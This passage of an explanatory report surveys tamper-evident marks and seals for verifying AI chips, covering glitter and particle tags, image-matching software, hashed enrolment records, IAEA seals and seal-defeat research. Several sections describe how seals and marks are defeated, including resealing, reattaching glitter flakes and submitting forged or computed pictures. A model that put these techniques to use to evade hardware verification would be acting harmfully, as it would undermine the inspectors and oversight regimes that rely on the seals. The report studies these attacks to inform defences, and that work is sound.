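More flakes make a pattern harder to copy, up to a point. *Random Mosaic* warns that if a polish contains too few flakes, someone could put them back by hand. In one of their own trials, the dys2p testers opened a sticker with glitter polish around its edge, broke two of the larger flakes loose and moved them back to their old positions. Only three or four small pieces ended up visibly out of place. Repairing a small part of a pattern is much easier than copying all of it, but hobbyists managed this repair in one of their first attempts. Too many flakes can also be a problem, because they overlap and hide one another.

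Mixing colours makes a misplaced flake easier for a person to notice. In principle, four equally common colours would add two bits of information per flake, or 400 bits in the example. However, a copier who has bought the same glitter can sort the flakes by colour, so the difficulty of copying rises much less than the number of bits. Depth probably adds more difficulty than colour. Gonzales and colleagues found that moving the light by 90 degrees changed the image of a tag as much as replacing it with a different tag. A copy that looks perfect under light from one direction will fail under light from another unless its flakes also have the right tilts. A thick coat isn't always better, because a thief may be able to remove it in one piece and put it on another chip without copying anything.

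The most precise figures on copying come from simulations. *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (Lio, Nocentini and colleagues, 2022) studied a thin metal film full of randomly packed holes, read with a laser. A real film produced the equivalent of 448 independent bits when measured. The researchers then simulated copies with each hole slightly out of place. Errors of about 5 nanometres made a quarter of the bits wrong, more than the proposed limit of about a fifth, and the machines that write such patterns usually can't place holes that accurately. With errors of around 30 nanometres, the copy was no more similar to the original than an unrelated film.

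A reader that sensitive can also reject genuine marks. When Lio and colleagues read the same film again 30 minutes later, an average of 12 per cent of the bits had changed. From the spread they report, roughly one genuine reading in 50 would exceed the limit, even on a laboratory bench. They also note that a flat pattern is easier to copy than a deep one, because an electron microscope can map it directly.

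Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a well-designed particle tag, and Smartt and colleagues still described the tags as resistant to counterfeiting in 2014. Both papers come from Sandia and its collaborators, who developed the technology. There appears to be no published trial in which an independent team tried to copy whole tags and counted how many passed inspection. Machines for placing tiny parts have improved since 1992, so Tolk's claim needs testing again.

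The cost of copying the mark may deter smugglers more than states. Tolk thought an adversary might spend several million dollars per tag to defeat some systems, which is far more than an AI chip is worth to a smuggler. A state might pay that much, and could also spread the cost by building one copying machine and using it on thousands of chips.

A cheater may be able to copy the digital record of an unclonable object instead of the object itself. Nadimi Goki and colleagues point out that this record is an ordinary file that anyone can duplicate. An owner who controls the camera or the computer connected to it can submit the enrolment picture in place of a new one.

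### Materials for an AI chip

The last column of the table is a judgement based on what the materials are made of and how they have performed elsewhere, because there are no tests on AI chips.

| Mark | What makes copying hard | How an inspector reads it | Likely trouble in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitter lacquer | Position and colour of many flakes | Phone or camera | Cleaning solvents can soften it, and handling can chip it |
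| Reflective flakes in epoxy | Position, tilt and depth | Camera with lamps at several angles | Some resins soften when warm, and the patch is hard to remove |
| Dyed fibres or droplets | Position, and colour under ultraviolet light | Phone and ultraviolet lamp | Dyes can fade, and the bare film is weak |
| Nanoparticles | Features too small to place one by one | Microscope or laser | Dust, grease and slight misalignment |
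| Package texture | Fine relief that is part of the package | Microscope | The cooler hides some of it, and wear or cleaning can change it |

The main doubt about Sandia's original recipe is whether it can withstand heat. Merkle and colleagues report that the resin does not decompose until above 400 °C but changes from glassy to rubbery at 50 °C, and AI chips commonly run hotter than that under load. Tolk requires a resin stiff enough to stop the particles from shifting after it has set. Merkle and colleagues tested the mixture on circuit boards and computer chips at −41 to 71 °C, but they measured the force needed to pull it apart, not whether the particles had moved. They found it somewhat stronger when warm, though the results varied. Putting the mark on a cooler part of the module, such as the rear plate or the edge of the board, would reduce the problem. The top of the package is a poor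 place anyway because a layer of resin would get in the way of the cooler.

A two-part epoxy might work better. Merkle and colleagues tried one that set in about five minutes without a lamp. When they pulled samples off a circuit board, the epoxy usually broke internally before it came away from the surface, so a thief who tried to move a tag to another chip would usually get fragments. The disadvantage is that the epoxy is permanent. Huang supplies clear epoxy with a small secure computer called Precursor so that buyers can seal its circuits themselves, but according to bunniestudios, the company cannot repair or replace a unit after that. An AI chip under warranty would need a patch small enough to leave every connector and removable part free. Metal-coated flakes should also be kept away from bare electrical contacts.

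Glitter lacquer is easier to remove, which helps with repairs but means routine cleaning could destroy it. An owner could then claim that a missing mark was removed by accident. Lacquer would suit a short period, such as shipment from the factory to a data centre, better than five years in a server.

Dyed fibres have been used to try to make a random label that shoppers can check. Bruno, Lio and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Physical Unclonable Functions based on non-deterministically distributed Dye-Doped Fibers and Droplets*, used a strong electric field to spin a mat of fluorescent polymer fibres and spray droplets of another dye on top. Under an ultraviolet lamp, a phone app maps the droplets in about two seconds. When the researchers compared a label with a rotated picture of itself, the app matched at least 20 per cent of the features, against less than 1 per cent for a different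 label. They call cloning impossible because the process is random. Randomness means that repeating the process will not produce the same label, but they did not test whether someone could place the droplets deliberately. The phone also records only a flat map, which is copyable under Bauder's rules. Checking the exact mix of colours with a spectrometer, or the speckle with a laser, would make forgery harder. The film is fragile unless sandwiched between adhesive sheets, and its polymer dissolves in water, so a data centre would need the laminated version.

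Nanoparticles make the pattern even finer. Lio and colleagues mention versions that use thin layers of metal nanoparticles or random silver structures. A forger cannot realistically pick up and place such particles one by one, but they are also too small to see with a phone. Inspection equipment has to return to almost exactly the same spot on the mark, and a film of dust or thermal paste could spoil the reading. These marks seem better suited to a workshop that receives modules taken out of their servers than to an inspection in the aisle.

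The natural texture of the package can serve as the random pattern, without any coating. Moulded plastic, circuit board and machined metal all have small irregularities that differ from one item to the next. Tolk considers features that are part of the item the most secure, because nobody can peel them off and move them. Using them would also avoid the objection to gluing foreign material onto expensive hardware. A forger who grinds the surface to change an engraved number, as in the remarked graphics cards, also destroys the original texture, so the chip no longer matches its record.

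The closest arms-control precedents are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Pacific Northwest Laboratories built a video microscope that recorded the fine surface structure of printed labels so an inspector could compare it with an earlier image. Hill and colleagues thought it might work for inventories, but they saw only a demonstration and sample images. They wanted a computer to judge the images instead of the inspector because some of the differences were very subtle. The same laboratory used ultrasound to read the internal structure of missile casings. In BDM's tests, the method very rarely produced a false match between two places on the casings, but it too often failed to match repeat readings of the same place, mainly because the scanner had to return to almost exactly the same position. Reading the texture of a chip package with a microscope would involve a similar difficulty,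 and scratches, thermal paste and repeated removal of the cooler would add to it.

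## Photographing the mark and comparing it later

To check a random pattern, an inspector photographs it and compares the picture with the one taken at enrolment. Two pictures of the same pattern never match exactly, so the inspector needs a way to make them as alike as possible and a rule for how much difference to tolerate. The evidence again comes from arms control, anti-counterfeiting research and people who protect laptops, not from AI chips.

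The procedure below mostly follows Sandia's practice with reflective particle tags.

1. Clean the surface. Merkle and colleagues rubbed it lightly with an abrasive and wiped it with propyl alcohol before applying the tag. On later visits an inspector should only remove dust, since solvent can soften some lacquers.
2. Position the camera. Tolk puts the tolerance at about a millimetre, beyond which the pattern of reflections changes significantly. A frame around the mark helps, as do alignment marks under the resin.
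3. Light the mark with one lamp at a time, from fixed directions, and block out the room's own light.
4. Take the enrolment pictures, at least one for each lamp, and check the focus on the spot.
5. Store the pictures with the chip's number, the date and the positions of the lamps.
6. At the inspection, photograph the mark again with the same lamps in the same positions.
7. Align each new picture with the enrolment picture from the same lamp.
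8. Compare the two and score how similar they are.
9. Accept the mark or repeat the reading. If it fails again, examine it under a microscope before accusing anyone.

Sandia's handheld reader automates much of this. Smartt and colleagues describe how the operator holds it about 10 centimetres from the tag and lines up two sets of crosshairs on a screen. The camera then takes about 100 pictures in just over a second while three lamps flash in turn, and the software keeps the four best pictures for each lamp. The reader doesn't touch the hardware, so it would suit a crowded server, although the 2014 prototype needed a cable to a desktop computer.

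### Why the lamp has to move

Each flake acts as a tiny mirror, so the lamp's position determines which ones flash. Suppose the camera points straight down and the lamp is 40 degrees to its left. If we ignore the slight bending of light in the resin, only flakes tilted about 20 degrees to the left will flash. When the lamp moves to 40 degrees on the right, only those tilted about 20 degrees to the right will flash.

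The bright spots on a flat print of a photograph are ink, so they stay in the same places wherever the lamp is. Smartt and colleagues did not test prints, but their results suggest that a print of a picture taken under one lamp might pass under that lamp but should fail under the others. When they compared pictures of the same tag, between 8 and 36 per cent of the visual landmarks matched if the lamp was the same, and fewer than 1 per cent matched if the lamps were different.

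An inspector who takes only one picture loses this protection. A cheater might also use a small screen that changes its image as the lamps switch. Tolk recommends using a handheld microscope to confirm that the reflections come from real particles of the right size, shape and material.

### Comparing by eye

In the simplest comparison, one person looks at two pictures on a screen. Small differences are easy to miss when the pictures are side by side, so some people who seal laptops with glitter nail polish switch rapidly between them instead. *Blink comparison* describes a free app for doing this with a reference picture and a new one. Unchanged flakes seem to stay still, while a missing flake blinks and a displaced one jumps. The pictures have to be lined up first, or every flake will jump.

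People can recognise a pattern easily and still miss a good forgery of it. The pictures from Tolk's instant camera looked like a starry sky, and experienced operators matched them very reliably by their "constellations". But they couldn't always tell whether a constellation had moved slightly, so they could have missed a careful counterfeit. TheBlaze's *What glitter nail polish might have to do with laptop security* (2014) quotes Wired's warning that a similar-looking blob of nail polish might also fool the human eye, which is why experts advised photographing the original.

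Tolk's operators compared prints. Switching rapidly between two pictures might help them do better, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much. It would also be tedious, because an inspector who checks 50 modules under four lamps has 200 pairs of pictures to compare.

### Comparing by software

Gonzales and colleagues describe a program that matches pictures of Sandia's tags. It first finds landmarks, patches that stand out from their surroundings over a wide range of brightness settings. One tag image had 12,215 of them. The program describes the shading around each landmark with 128 numbers that stay nearly the same if the picture rotates or changes size. It then pairs each landmark with the most similar one in the other picture, and keeps the pair only if the match is at least 20 per cent better than the next best.

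Some of these pairs will be wrong, so the program looks for a set that fits together geometrically. It picks three pairs at random, works out the shift, rotation and change of scale that would line them up, and counts how many other pairs land within one pixel of where they should. After many tries, it keeps the alignment that fits the most pairs. The score is the number of pairs that fit divided by the number of landmarks in the new picture.

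The program also checks whether the alignment is plausible. Since the reader returns to almost the same position, Gonzales and colleagues allowed a shift of less than 100 pixels, a rotation of less than 2 degrees and a change of scale of less than 2 per cent. Even without a minimum score, this check accepted all 1,005 genuine comparisons and rejected all the false ones.

A good score does not prove that the whole mark is intact. Gonzales and colleagues warn that their program cannot detect changes to a small area. They planned to subtract one aligned picture from the other and look for patches that differ, though the software would have to distinguish an accidental scratch from a cut. The choice of passing score also needs more evidence. Smartt and colleagues set theirs arbitrarily at 5 per cent and tested only two tags, and one genuine reading scored 7.9 per cent.

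Researchers still use landmark matching. Lio, Bruno and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust Speckle Pattern Authentication by Scale Invariant Feature Transform algorithm*, applied it to laser speckle and found that it still worked after they rotated, enlarged or cropped the pictures. Different speckle patterns shared fewer than five landmarks, while a picture compared with itself shared more than 400. The figure of 400 is a best case, because an inspector has to compare two separate photographs.

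*Laser-Scrawled Random Plasmonic Metasurface in Nanoseconds for Physical Unclonable Functions* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example. The researchers used a laser to melt a silver film into random droplets, then photographed each pattern repeatedly with deliberate disturbances. In one comparison of two photographs of the same pattern, 79 per cent of the paired landmarks fitted together geometrically, against 16 per cent for two different patterns. The researchers accepted a match if at least 30 per cent fitted and there were at least 40 of them.

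### RAPTOR and later systems

*Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes RAPTOR, a Purdue University system that uses machine learning to distinguish tampering from ordinary wear. The team proposes embedding a random scatter of gold nanoparticles in chips or their packaging. RAPTOR reads the pattern through a microscope and measures the distance between every pair of the 56 largest particles, 1,540 distances in all. These stay the same if the picture shifts or rotates, so the pictures need no alignment. A neural network then compares the distances and particle sizes with the earlier record and judges whether someone has tampered with the pattern.

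The researchers generated 10,000 images by rearranging 2,400 particles from 40 real photographs. They also simulated tampering by heat, which moved the particles by small random amounts, and by tearing, which pushed them away from a cut. In the hardest case, the attacker filled the gap with new particles at the original density, which made the average spacing look normal again. RAPTOR judged 97.6 per cent of the patterns correctly, in 80 milliseconds each. The best of the simpler distance measures did only 6.4 per cent worse.

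An accuracy of nearly 98 per cent is less useful for inspection when few chips have been tampered with, because most alarms would be false. If 50 of an owner's 10,000 chips had been tampered with, and RAPTOR made errors at the same rate on tampered and untouched chips, it would catch about 49 of the 50 but also raise about 240 false alarms. In Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* (2024), the team's leader, Alexander Kildishev, called the system a proof of concept. There appears to be no published test on physically damaged chips.

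In 2026 another Purdue group made marks easier to read under poor conditions by training a neural network to place pictures of the same gold pattern close together in a mathematical space and pictures of different patterns far apart. Purdue University's *Gold nanoparticles create an unclonable security feature* reports that the system identified patterns with 99.9 per cent accuracy. It tolerated colour changes and sideways shifts of up to 20 per cent, while older methods that reduce a picture to black and white failed most of the tests. Each pattern is about a fifth of the width of a hair, so an inspector would still need a microscope.

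Using different cameras at enrolment and inspection causes another difficulty. *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026) studies printed patterns enrolled with a controlled camera and checked with ordinary phones. A neural network uses the enrolment picture and the original design to predict how the genuine print should look in the phone's picture. This improved accuracy, even on cheap phones and against copies made with machine learning. A factory could similarly enrol chips with a good camera and let inspectors use phones. But the technique needs a digital design for each pattern, which glitter doesn't have.

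### False accepts and false rejects

*Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (2024) gives the standard definitions of the two possible errors. A false accept occurs when the verifier judges readings from two different objects to be from the same object. A false reject occurs when the verifier judges two readings from the same object to be from different objects.

As an example, suppose the software turns each picture into 256 independent bits, and the verifier accepts a reading if up to 25 per cent of them (64 bits) differ from the enrolment record. Each bit of a random other pattern has an even chance of differing, so about 128 will differ on average. The probability that 64 or fewer differ is

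[C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,64)] / 2^256 < 2^−48.3 ≈ 3 × 10^−15

where C(256,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. So a random other pattern passes less than about 3 times in 10^15. This limit comes from a standard shortcut called the Chernoff bound, and adding up the terms exactly gives about 2 in 10^16.

Bits taken from a real picture are rarely independent, because neighbouring parts of the picture tend to be alike. Xu and colleagues produced keys of 1,600 bits. If those bits were independent, the share that differs between two patterns would have a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. They measured 2.5 points, which is what 400 independent bits would give. 400 bits are still ample, but a verifier who treated all 1,600 as independent would greatly overestimate the protection.

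Ageing and dirt change some bits of a genuine mark. To avoid rejecting it, the verifier has to set a threshold that allows more differences, which makes false accepts more likely. The table shows the effect for 256 independent bits, assuming each has a 20 per cent chance of having changed.

| Share of bits that may differ | Chance that a random other pattern passes | Chance that the old, dirty mark fails |
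|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 2 in 10^23 | Nearly half |
| 25 per cent | 2 in 10^16 | 2 in 100 |
| 30 per cent | 3 in 10^11 | 8 in 100,000 |
| 35 per cent | 6 in 10^7 | 1 in 10^8 |

A longer key allows a looser limit on how many bits may differ. In *Authentication of optical physical unclonable functions based on single-pixel detection* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues reduced the false-accept rate to around 10^−28 by lengthening the key and reducing noise. *Bionic Optical Physical Unclonable Functions for Authentication and Encryption* (2021) allowed 38.8 per cent of the bits to differ, and the same pattern passed at every temperature tested between 26 and 70 °C. That is encouraging for hot hardware, but with only 256 independent bits, that limit would accept roughly one wrong pattern in 5,000.

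The verifier can also reduce accidental matches by using the chip's engraved number to look up a single record. At a limit of 35 per cent, comparing one unregistered pattern with 20 million records would produce about 12 false matches.

These probabilities don't apply to a deliberate copy, which is made from the right pattern. A copy with a 20 per cent chance of error in each bit is statistically the same as the old, dirty mark in the table, so it would pass the 25 per cent limit 98 times in 100.

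Moulding can reproduce some random surfaces. In *Identification of a replicable optical security element using laser speckle*, Smolovich, Frolov and colleagues (2024) moulded polymer replicas of rough Teflon plates with sub-micrometre precision and authenticated them by comparing their speckle. Moulding would not reproduce flakes buried under a smooth top coat, but it might reproduce the bare texture of a chip's package.

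### Keeping the record honest

A match shows only that the mark agrees with the record. Someone who can replace the enrolment picture doesn't have to copy the mark, so who takes that picture, when they take it and who keeps it matter as much as the glitter pattern.

Nitrokey's *Verify Sealed Hardware* describes a simple way to check computers sent by post for tampering. The seller puts glitter over the screws, photographs each one and emails the pictures to the buyer, who compares them with the seals using a magnifying glass. To swap the seals unnoticed, a thief would have to alter the email as well as open the parcel. Similarly, an AI chip factory could photograph the mark on a new chip before shipment and send the picture directly to the verifier.

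If chips are already in data centres, inspectors would have to enrol them on site, preferably with both sides present and each keeping a copy of the record. Distrust recommends a similar procedure for laptops, in which two operators each hold a copy of a digitally signed picture. Without the signature, an attacker could replace the file. Another version of its guide adds an instant-camera print that the operators compare with the digital record.

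Whoever holds the signing key could later sign a different picture and backdate it. Publishing a hash of the picture at enrolment prevents this. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to work out the picture from the code or to make another file with the same code. Anyone can later hash the stored picture and compare the result with the published hash. Hashes cannot be used to compare marks, because every new photograph, even of the same mark, has a different hash.

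Millions of pictures would need millions of hashes, but a Merkle tree combines them into one. The computer hashes each picture, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. For four pictures A, B, C and D:

root = hash(hash(hash(A), hash(B)), hash(hash(C), hash(D)))

If anyone changes picture A, the root changes. To prove that picture A is in the record, the registry gives the inspector the picture, the hash of B, and the combined hash of C and D. The inspector then recalculates the root from these. A tree of 20 million pictures has 25 levels, so the inspector would need only about 25 hashes. The inspector would not see any of the other pictures.

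The fingerprint that Cankaya wants TSMC to publish for its production records is the root of such a tree. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chip numbers, without disclosing the size of the batch, and could show individual entries to cleared inspectors if needed. Cankaya points out that web browsers already rely on the same mechanism, in a public log of more than 2.5 billion website certificates. Cankaya is mainly concerned about an insider editing the database to hide diverted chips. Cankaya argues that TSMC should publish early because people will trust a root more if it predates any dispute.

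Chip numbers follow a known format, so someone who obtained the hash of an entry could try every plausible number until one matched. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this. Photographs mostly don't need this precaution.

If the factory leaves chips out of its records, or an owner presents the wrong module at enrolment, the published Merkle root will preserve the error. Cankaya considers a false original record at TSMC somewhat contrived, because TSMC would have had to hide chips before governments had much reason to want secret ones. That argument is weaker for photographs of chips already in use, since their owners would know about the new rules before anyone enrolled the hardware. Both sides also need backups of the photographs, because the root can't restore lost ones.

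### When the owner supplies the pictures

An owner who takes the inspection pictures can send the enrolment picture again. Software can detect an exact duplicate, but the owner can shift the picture, blur it or change its brightness. AI image generators can also produce a convincing photograph of a server with the right patch of glitter on it.

An owner can also make a more precise forgery by photographing the mark under many lamps, calculating each flake's position and tilt, and having a computer draw the flakes that would flash under any other lamp. This is much easier than making a physical copy because nobody has to place any flakes. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers predicted the speckle from one type of optical pattern very accurately.

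One remedy is to make unpredictable requests, as verifiers can with laser-read tokens. The verifier might choose the lamp's direction at the last moment and demand a picture within seconds. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) describes a login system that uses the same principle to recognise people by their brain signals. The system shows a new sequence of images each time, so the peaks in an old recording have the wrong timing. Forging a response to an unseen sequence is still an open problem for brain signals. Forgery is probably easier for glitter, because a small mirror's reflection is simple to calculate. Unpredictable requests should therefore stop an owner from reusing old pictures, but the owner may still be able to compute new ones.

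The verifier also has to know the correct response to each request. In 2025 speckle experiments, Lio and colleagues recorded one pattern's responses to 200 patterns of light. A verifier could likewise enrol a mark under far more lamp positions than it expects to use, and keep those pictures secret from the owner.

A better remedy is for inspectors to bring their own camera. Distrust recommends one with no radio that saves its pictures on a removable card, which should also reassure an owner worried about what else the camera might transmit. If the camera stays on site, or the inspector is watching by video, the verifier has to establish where the images come from. *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (2025) describes a camera that uses a changeable mask instead of a lens. Each mask pattern leaves a fingerprint in the image, so a verifier who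 knew which pattern was in use could check whether the picture came from that camera, but this would not rule out that the camera had photographed a fake mark or a screen.

Tolk suggests that inspectors remove some marks at random and analyse them at home, which would deter most attempts at forgery. Before leaving, they would have to put a new mark on each of those chips and enrol it.

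## Sealing hardware so that opening or removal shows

A mark identifies only the part it is on. If someone unscrews a module's cover and fits it over a different circuit board, a patch of glitter lacquer on the cover will still match its enrolment picture. A patch that runs across the joint between the cover and the board also acts as a seal, because separating the two parts should crack the lacquer.

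Breaking a seal doesn't help a cheater if the inspector can see that it is broken. Roger Johnston led a team that spent many years attacking seals, at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, counts a seal as defeated only if the attacker removes it and reseals the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without anyone noticing.

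*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many protections against tampering exist but have had little testing on high-performance AI chips. The evidence on seals comes mostly from nuclear inspections, voting machines and laptops.

### Labels, wires, lacquer and boxes

| Seal | What has to break | What the inspector looks for | What innocent damage looks like |
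|---|---|---|---|
| Adhesive label across a seam | The label or a layer of its ink or glue | Tears, a "void" message, weak adhesion, altered print | Corners lifted by heat or dust, gaps from careless application |
| Wire loop through both parts | The wire or the body that grips it | The right number, an unbroken wire, marks on the body | Kinks and scuffs from knocks |
| Glitter lacquer over a screw or joint | The lacquer film | Flakes missing or displaced since the enrolment picture | Hairline cracks from vibration or repeated heating, chips from handling |
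| Sealed enclosure | The shell | Holes, repairs, changes in the surface | Dents, discolouration, worn edges |

Labels are cheap and quick to apply, but how well they work depends on the surface. Appel (2011) warns in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* that a tape suited to cardboard boxes may lift easily from a steel cabinet. Weak adhesion can be the only sign of tampering, so a thorough inspector has to peel the label off and replace it. Stickier glue can make a label harder to apply. New Jersey's director of elections ruined nine pieces of one very sticky tape during a demonstration before he got one to work, and even the pieces he managed to apply had gaps that an inspector could have mistaken for tampering.

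A wire seal has to pass through a handle or a pair of aligned holes, so it is easier to use on a rack door than on a module. The loop also has to be tight. On some New Jersey voting machines, the plastic strap was so flexible that Appel could take off the cover with the strap still in place.

*Random Mosaic* considers it safer to paint glitter lacquer directly over a screw than around the edge of a sticker. However, the lacquer is hard to photograph properly if the screw sits in a deep hole. The paper's preferred version adds epoxy resin, which also makes legitimate repairs harder.

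A label, wire or lacquer seal covers only one joint, so an intruder may find another way in. An enclosure covers every side, but an AI server's enclosure needs openings for power, data and cooling.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used the same basic seal since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes it as a copper and brass cap, no larger than a coin, that snaps shut over a wire looped around a container or hatch. Before a seal goes out, staff number it, scratch random patterns on its inner surfaces, add solder and photograph the result. On a later visit, sometimes years afterwards, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the inside with the photograph.

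The pattern is inside the seal, so the owner cannot spend years studying it, as it could with a glitter patch. The inspector cannot see it on site either, and has to wait for the laboratory to confirm that the seal is genuine. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that the materials cost perhaps a dollar per seal, but that examining the returned seals takes about two staff. They look and feel for anything suspicious, a method Smartt called relatively subjective. Smartt mentioned about 18,000 seals a year, at which rate each examiner would have to check about 40 every working day.

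The IAEA has developed a successor that inspectors can check on the spot. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) expected this to give faster results. The seal's aluminium and polycarbonate parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. An inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares them with new ones at the next visit. According to the IAEA, the handheld reader also logs who attached and checked each seal, where and when, which inspectors used to record by hand. The agency planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal caps. If an inspector can photograph the pattern without opening the seal, the owner of the sealed hardware presumably can too.

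The IAEA's rules for using seals matter as much as the seals themselves. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* explains that the agency lets a site's own staff apply seals or remove them, but not both. Staff who did both could open a container in between, and the agency would have only their word that they had not. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) write in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that inspectors should replace seals periodically, because an adversary has more time to plan an attack on a seal that stays in place longer.

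Inspectors also have to be able to return to check the seals. An IAEA report (2026) describes a January 2026 letter warning Iran that, without declarations and access, the agency could not rule out that declared nuclear material had been diverted.

An AI data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would need 12,500 seals to put one on each server. That is nearly three quarters of the roughly 17,000 passive seals that the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021.

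### Most seals take a minute or two to defeat

Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 kinds of seal with computer systems in mind. By 2006 the Los Alamos team had studied 244 in detail and found ways to defeat all 244 with low-technology methods. Over half of the 244 were in use for critical applications and 19 per cent played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Johnston's slides for the hacker conference ShmooCon (2010). The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal, by one well-practised person.

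| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking one more seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. Expensive seals were hardly any better than cheap ones, since each extra dollar on the price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack.

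The evidence that inspectors would have missed the tampering is less complete than the timings. For 14 per cent of the team's 393 attacks, seal users or inspectors examined tampered seals and failed to notice the tampering, with half of these attacks tested in rigorous blind tests. For another 52 per cent, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team relied on its own judgement for the remaining 34 per cent.

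DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reprints a list of myths about seals from Johnston's team, including the idea that seals have no value because all of them can fail. By Johnston's count, 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seal. Another 27 per cent had feasible but more difficult countermeasures. Johnston recommends that inspectors learn the likely attacks on the particular seal they use and practise on tampered samples.

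General expertise in tamper detection may not help inspectors much. *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, describes a 2006 experiment by Sonia Trujillo. She tampered with nine of 30 food and drug products and asked 71 tamper-detection experts to pick three suspects out of ten. The experts did no better than chance. The instructions allowed only four seconds per product, although most of the experts took longer. An inspector who can compare a seal with a photograph taken when it was enrolled should find the task easier.

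Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold information while intact and erase it when someone opens them. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to recreate the erased information. One electronic version shows a new number every minute or so. If an inspector returns without a valid number, either someone has opened the seal or the inspector never looked at it. The Los Alamos team built nearly two dozen prototypes, both mechanical and electronic, but an owner worried about spying might object to the electronic ones.

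Even weak seals may be useful if cheating requires tampering with many servers. In *Part II* of their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that it would probably be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. By Johnston's figures, one practised person taking 1.4 minutes per seal could defeat one seal on each of 12,500 servers in about 290 hours, with under $8,000 of extra materials. Avoiding mistakes would be harder. If one resealed server in 100 had visible damage, an inspector who carefully examined 100 resealed servers would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one with damage.

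### New Jersey's voting machines

In 2008, most New Jersey counties used the same model of electronic voting machine, and the state relied mainly on seals to show whether anyone had replaced the chips that held the machines' software. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who examined the machines as an expert witness in a lawsuit, set out eight conditions that a sealing system must meet. The seal must be in place whenever an attacker could have access, and there must be no way around it. It must be difficult to remove and replace the seal or to substitute another. The other four concern people, who must keep protected records, check seals against them, receive training and act on anything suspicious.

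New Jersey's first system for sealing its voting machines failed at almost every step. The machines had a hole for a seal on the circuit-board cover, but Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* reports that it was empty. A repairman had probably removed the seal to change the batteries, and nobody had replaced it. Poll workers were supposed to record a seal number on election forms, but half of a sample of 50 forms had no valid number. In November 2008, Appel sent observers to five polling places, and at two of them workers left the removed seals on the floor.

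The state responded by adding seals, then changed them after Appel showed that they did not work. In court, Appel removed and replaced a full set in under 45 minutes, including about seven minutes to open and close the machine, although he had little practice with most of the seals. The judge wrote that most of them "appeared unaltered" to an untrained eye.

A later plan called for six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified that, in his experience, even nuclear safeguards used at most three seals. He said the number in the plan would make security worse because inspectors could not give each seal enough attention. Extra seals on AI servers would likewise help only if inspectors could still check every one properly, which is a reason to combine a seal with a camera or a guard instead.

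In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write down a procedure, train its inspectors and keep proper records. By September the state had hired a company to provide training but had not chosen the seals. Appel doubted that even a good procedure would be enough. Other researchers had found ways to alter the machine's behaviour without touching any of the sealed parts.

Appel thinks seals can work when the container is designed for them, they are used for a limited time, attackers have limited access, and the institution has a reason to report problems. A crate of AI chips travelling from the factory to a data centre could meet those conditions. A server that spends five years in its owner's building meets few of them, although a foreign inspector would have a strong reason to report a broken seal. The owner's rivals might also break seals to make an honest owner look guilty. Appel describes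 a similar threat to elections, in which someone destroys seals to cast doubt on the result.

### The 2018 glitter contest

Glitter seals have a better reputation than ordinary labels, but they have also been defeated. *Random Mosaic*, discussing glitter polish over screws, reports that the contestant hoodiePony opened and reattached three of four seals in the Tamper Evident Challenge at the 2018 OzSecCon conference. The dys2p testers did not know how hoodiePony did it. hoodiePony (2022), in *Glitter nail polish vs the Evil Maid*, advertised a talk on defeating such seals with household items and suggested that a hotel maid might learn to do it without long training.

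The contest had only four seals, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. But reattaching an original seal is a different attack from copying its pattern, and the huge number of possible glitter patterns gives no protection against someone who can open the joint and put the same flakes back in place.

The dys2p testers suggest using more flakes, adding epoxy and comparing photographs. More flakes would give an intruder more places to make a mistake, and software comparing photographs taken under several lamps could detect small changes that people miss. No published trial appears to have measured how much these measures help against a skilled attacker.

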